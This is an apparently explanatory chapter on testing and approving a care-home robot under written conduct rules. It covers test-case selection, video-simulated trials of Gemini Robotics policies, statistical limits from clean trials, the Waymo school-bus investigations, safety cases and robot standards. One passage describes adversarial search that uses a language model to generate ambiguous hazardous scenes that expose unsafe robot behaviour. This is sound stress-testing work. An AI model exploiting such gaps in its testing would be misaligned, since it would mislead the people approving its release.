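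In some cases, the tester can't mark the robot's response right or wrong until the committee has made a decision. For example, if a resident who never agreed to be approached has fallen and is unconscious, the committee must first decide whether R1 or R3 gives way. Until then, the tester can only record what the robot does.

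## Testing the whole robot and deciding on release

Before the care home lets the robot work among residents, somebody has to test the planner, motor policy, monitor, sensors and brakes together, in rooms like the ones in the home. These tests are slow and expensive, and the most important ones are too dangerous to run with a real resident. The tester therefore has to choose cases carefully, and the people who decide on release have to know how much they can conclude if the robot passes them all.

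### Choosing the cases

Engineers usually start with *scripted scenarios*, written in advance, such as a man falling and not answering, or two visitors blocking a fire doorway. Scripts are good for comparing versions of a robot, because every version can face the same ones, but they cover only what their writers thought of. The number of combinations also grows quickly. The ten yes-or-no facts about a handover gave 1,024 combinations, too many to act out with a real robot. But many faults, like the conflicts in the SLEEC rules, need only two or three facts to coincide. Six well-chosen runs can cover every combination of values for any two of the ten facts, and twelve can do so for any three. The tester needs a few more runs if some combinations are impossible.

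*Random sampling* draws cases from a record of what actually happens, such as a month of residents' requests. It is the method that gives a failure rate, because the sample has the same mix of cases as the robot's real work. Its weakness is rare events. Suppose 1% of requests are for hot drinks from people with a tremor. A random sample of 300 requests would contain about three of them. The tester can instead run 200 tremor cases and 200 others, and weight the results by how often each kind occurs. If the robot breaks R5 in 20 of the tremor cases and one of the others, the overall rate is

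0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.5% ≈ 0.6%

*Adaptive search* changes a simulated test step by step to find failures. A program simulates a delivery past a sleeping resident, computes R1's robustness score, then slightly changes the position of her chair, the lighting or the robot's load and runs the simulation again. If the score falls, the program keeps the change and tries another. The score might start at 0.40 and reach −0.03 on the fortieth run. A negative score means the robot violated R1, which might not have happened for months in ordinary deliveries.

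The program kept choosing cases that brought the robot closer to a violation, so one violation in 40 runs doesn't mean that the robot breaks R1 2.5% of the time. A search that finds no violations doesn't put an upper limit on the violation rate either, because it may have stopped where every small change raised the score, although a larger change would have exposed a fault. The results can still guide random sampling. If the search finds that dim light matters, the tester can run more random cases in dim light and weight them to correct for the extra sampling.

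### Trials in generated video

Simulation avoids the danger of staging accidents, but somebody has to build every object in a conventional simulator, and soft objects and people are hard to imitate. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) replaces the conventional simulator with generated video. The Google DeepMind team further trained the video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots. Given the current camera images and a sequence of planned arm positions, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. The motor policy receives these images as if they were real and plans another second of movement, and the video model generates the result. After eight seconds, a person watches the clip and marks whether the task was done.

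The team tested eight versions of a motor policy for a two-armed robot on five tabletop tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. It also ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots to check the predictions from the video. Some trials used ordinary scenes. For others, the team used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the picture, then recreated the edited scene on a real table.

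The eight versions ranked in nearly the same order in the video as in reality, and the predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones. For the best version, the video also correctly predicted that extra toys would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. To measure ranking error, the team found, for each item, the largest real difference between it and any item whose order relative to it was reversed in the video, then averaged these differences. Suppose three versions really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, and the video predicts 50%, 55% and 20%. The top two are swapped and really differ by 10 percentage points, so the error is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.07. The error in ranking the kinds of change was 0.06.

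In the invented example, as in the team's real predictions, the success rates in the simulated video are too low, although they rank the policies almost correctly. A care home could use such a simulator to choose between two policies, but not to state how often either one fails. Low simulated success can also make a robot look safer than it is. If the simulated robot keeps dropping the cup on the way, for example, it never gets as far as handing hot tea to the wrong person.

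A tester can partly correct the error by running some cases both in video and on the real robot. Suppose 2,000 video runs show violations in 6% of cases. In 100 cases run both ways, the video shows seven violations and the real robot commits four. The video overstates the rate by about 3 points, so a better estimate is 3%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 real runs, and further video runs wouldn't reduce it.

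The 1,600 trials measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it broke a rule. To test safety, the team used the video to search for faults. A language model proposed scenes and requests, and a filter kept only those that contained a hazard, were ambiguous, and required both the picture and the words to judge. One example is a request to "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. The team left out plainly dangerous requests, because a check on the request could block those before the robot moved. The search found unsafe behaviour, and the team reproduced some of it on real robots. These faults are real, but a search of this kind doesn't measure how often they occur.

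The clips also last only eight seconds and show a robot at a table, while R3 may require the robot to wait beside someone for fifteen minutes. Every version did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the versions hard to rank. In one clip, the robot reaches for a banana after being told to pick up a pink brush. A tester who saw that would want to know what the care-home robot does when a resident asks it for a hearing aid it has never seen.

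### What a clean record proves

Suppose the real robot makes 300 randomly chosen deliveries and breaks no rule. If it had a probability *p* of breaking a rule on each delivery, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, meaning that a robot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. For *n* clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is approximately 3/*n*.

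A limit of 1% still allows an average of two violations a day if the rule applies to 200 of the robot's actions each day. The table assumes this workload and two minutes for each trial.

| Clean trials | Highest rate they leave open | Violations at that rate | Robot time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days | 1,000 hours |
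| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 500 days | 10,000 hours |

One robot would have to run trials day and night for nearly 14 months to establish the limit in the last row, 1 in 100,000. The true rate may be far below these limits, or even zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

One violation in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the robot then needs roughly 170 more clean trials to bring it back to 1%. If the engineers repair the fault instead, they have a different robot and must start counting again. Repeated attempts also make a lucky result more likely. A robot that really fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean trials. A manufacturer that makes ten such attempts, changes nothing that matters in between and reports only the best one has about a 40% chance of a clean result.

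The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 deliveries consist of 30 room layouts with ten repeats each, and repeats always turn out the same way, they count as only 30 trials and the limit rises to nearly 10%. A delivery counts towards a rule's limit only if the rule applies to it. If only 40 of the 300 routes pass through a fire doorway, the limit for R4 is about 7%. If the person scoring the runs misses one violation in five, the 1% limit becomes 1.25%.

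Any limit the tester reaches applies only to the conditions of the test. Three hundred clean deliveries in daylight don't establish a limit for the night shift, when the lights are dim and confused residents may be wandering. Moving the robot to another home also changes the conditions, because the corridors, residents and staff are different.

A new planner or motor policy changes the robot, even if it looks the same and has the same constitution. Small changes can matter: adding an ordinary object reversed a fifth of one planner's refusals. Nobody will repeat 300,000 trials after every monthly update, but a home can run the old scripts on both versions, compare them in simulation and take a fresh random sample. These checks may be enough to justify installing the update, but the limit found for the old version doesn't apply to the new one.

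### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Few rules seem clearer for a machine, because the bus signals when the rule applies. Yet by the summer of 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, they were still passing stopped school buses.

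In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which is based partly on the agency's filing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

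Waymo finished installing new software on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December, covering more than 3,000 vehicles. The recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was complete. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the repair was adequate or what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, opened its own investigation earlier in the year.

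The repair evidently didn't remove every cause, but NHTSA's statement doesn't rule out that it helped. Suppose the cars broke the rule 10 times in 1,000 encounters with stopped buses before the repair, and 15 times in 10,000 encounters afterwards. Most of the violations would have come after the repair, although the rate fell from 1% to 0.15%. To judge the repair, the investigators need the number of encounters as well as the number of violations. Waymo's statement about citations doesn't show that there were no violations, because a car receives a citation only if a camera or a witness records the violation and someone acts on it.

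Like the 300 deliveries for R4, the total mileage was a poor guide, because the cars drove nearly all of those miles with no stopped school bus in sight. According to NHTSA, the defect could make a car pass a bus after initially slowing or stopping, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the failure. Similarly, a test of R3 has to continue until the nurse arrives, because a robot may reach the fallen person correctly and then leave.

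In at least one case, a person contributed to the error. In January 2026, a Waymo car that had stopped behind a school bus drove on after a remote human agent gave it wrong information, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*. If the care-home robot asks a nurse whether a resident may have scissors, her answers are part of the system, so some trials should include a nurse who is busy or who mistakes one resident for another.

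### A safety case for R1

A *safety case* combines evidence from trials, proofs and benchmarks into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. No single trial, proof or benchmark is enough to justify releasing the robot. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following a fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is also built around a safety case.

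For R1, the care home could start from the reworded version, which restricts only the robot's own movement. The top claim might be that the robot keeps this rule on the ground floor, in daytime, in all but 1 in 10,000 of the encounters to which it applies. Several smaller claims have to hold for that one to be true:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula means what the committee meant | The committee's verdicts on 40 described runs | Residents also mind a robot that parks beside them |
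| The robot knows who has agreed | Comparison of its records with what residents say | A resident changes her mind and nobody records it |
| The sensors detect people in time | Trials with people walking, in wheelchairs and on the floor | Someone steps out of a bedroom 1.5 m ahead |
| After detecting a person, the robot stops in time | The stopping-distance proof and braking measurements | A running child or a wet floor |
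| The assembled robot keeps the rule | Random trials in the home | Trials that resemble each other too closely |
| Nothing important has changed since the tests | A log of software, repairs and furniture | An update that the supplier installs remotely |

For every entry in the right-hand column, the home needs further evidence, a change to the robot or a limit on its use, such as keeping it out of the lounge when grandchildren visit.

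A safety case can also support a lower rate than whole-robot trials could show in a reasonable time. Suppose 300 trials limit how often the planner and motor policy try to drive too close to 1%, and 300 others limit how often the monitor fails to stop them to 1%. If the monitor is no more likely to fail when the planner does, the chance of both failing is at most

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

Whole-robot trials would need 30,000 clean runs to show this directly. Combining the two limits lowers the confidence a little, to at least 90%, because either limit could be wrong. But if the planner and monitor share a camera, a resident under a grey blanket may be invisible to both, and the true chance that both fail could be close to 1%. The tester therefore has to check the monitor in the situations where the planner goes wrong, which is another use for adaptive search.

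A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A manufacturer that wants to sell a robot is also tempted to assume it is safe. The home would benefit from having an independent reviewer examine the case for reasons not to release the robot.

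### What the standards test

Passing a recognised safety standard provides part of the evidence, mostly about physical hazards. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482:2014 covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry. The draft ISO 25785-1 covers robots that have to keep their balance. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, point out that these standards evaluate collision forces, emergency stops and limits on movement. The standards don't test whether a robot can handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise that it should decline to act.

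ISO 13482 goes slightly further than the other standards by requiring that a robot's wrong decisions not create an unacceptable risk of harm. A manufacturer therefore has to consider, for example, what happens if the robot brings the wrong drink. But the standard doesn't include a test of whether the robot follows a written constitution.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is also mainly about physical safety, but some of its requirements come closer to governing conduct. Makers must ensure that machines with self-evolving behaviour stay within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct them at any time. Where relevant, a machine must communicate, in a way people understand, what it is about to do. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour.

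It's unclear whether a network whose weights are fixed at the factory counts as self-evolving. If it does, a learned detector that triggers the R1 stop would need outside assessment, but a planner that only decides which cup to fetch probably wouldn't, because choosing a cup isn't a safety function. Under the regulation, a care home that updates the robot with a planner the manufacturer hadn't provided for may also take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard that requires extra protection.

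China has gone furthest towards binding rules of conduct, although it hasn't written them yet. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots, and invited comments from 3 to 9 December. Zhou and Zhang (2026) list the planned requirements in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. A robot would have to indicate that it is a robot the whole time it is switched on. It would have to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, limit "excessive" emotional companionship and not encourage emotional dependence. It would also need a single control that turns off its emotional mode.

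The ministry was asking for comments on a plan to write these rules, though some news reports call them draft rules. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that the drafters have 18 months, so the text may not be ready before the middle of 2028. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are taking part. Eight other standards in the same package cover matters such as electrical and mechanical safety.

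The ministry considers existing standards inadequate for robots that imitate human interaction and work in elderly care, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *China Seeks To Regulate Relationships Between Humans and Robots* (2026). But the planned rules raise the same translation problems as the care home's. An inspector can check the off switch in a minute, but before anyone can test for "excessive" companionship, somebody has to decide how much is too much for a widow with no other visitors. The confirmation rule resembles R1, and its drafters will have to settle whether a resident with dementia can confirm anything. They will also have to define "humanoid", since it is unclear whether a robot with two arms and wheels qualifies.

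China's science ministry had issued ethical guidelines for robot research and development two days earlier. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call for people to be able to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation, and for developers of robots for the elderly to prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation. The guidelines are addressed to developers and don't set a test that a finished robot has to pass.

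| Document | Status in December 2026 | Physical hazards | Rules of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Yes | No |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Published | Yes | Only wrong decisions that could cause harm |
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft | Yes | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes | A few, such as staying within the defined task |
| China's humanoid ethics standard | Planned, not yet written | Left to other standards in the package | Yes, mainly on consent, privacy and emotional dependence |

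A robot could meet all the published standards and still hand a resident her neighbour's handbag, so the care home has to supply its own tests for most of R1 to R5.

### Permission for one robot in one building

Eide and Holt propose organising the final decision around the difference between what a robot can do and what it has permission to do. They would grant permission for one robot, one kind of task and one site at a time. The care-home robot might have permission to deliver meals in the dining room but not to help anyone out of a chair. Evidence from a care home wouldn't count towards permission to work in a private house. Any injury to a vulnerable person would end the permission automatically, and a near miss would suspend it.

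Their scheme is a company's proposal, not an established certificate, and the company would benefit if homes adopted it. Its minimum trial is also too short to confirm that a robot meets its threshold. To qualify for a fairly high level of autonomy, a robot would have to work under supervision for at least 400 hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one in 400 hours. But after one intervention in 400 hours, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be nearly 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the threshold. Even with no interventions, it could be as high as 0.75. A robot would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention to show that it meets the threshold. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their figures have not been validated empirically and should change as evidence accumulates.

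Narrow permission suits the care home because the home doesn't have to choose between full release and none. It could start with cold drinks on the ground floor, in daytime, with a member of staff in the room. R5 would then rarely matter, the member of staff could see whether the robot followed R1, and each day's work would add to the record. At 200 relevant actions a day, one robot would need more than four years to collect 300,000 trials. Ten homes with the same robot, software and conditions could do it in five months if they counted violations the same way.

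Residents would bear the risk while this evidence accumulated, so they or their families should know that the robot is still on trial. The home should decide in advance what would lead it to narrow or withdraw the permission. When a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, the company removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it worked on a fix. The care home might likewise stop all hot drinks after one scald, and return the robot to full supervision whenever the supplier changes the planner.

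The committee still has to decide how often the robot may break each rule. It may accept the robot coming within 0.95 m of a resident once a week if she can send it away, but it may not accept one scald a year. The home may also be unable to show before release that the robot breaks a rule as rarely as the committee requires. In that case the committee can restrict the robot further, add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the planner (such as a cup that can't spill), or leave the task to the staff.
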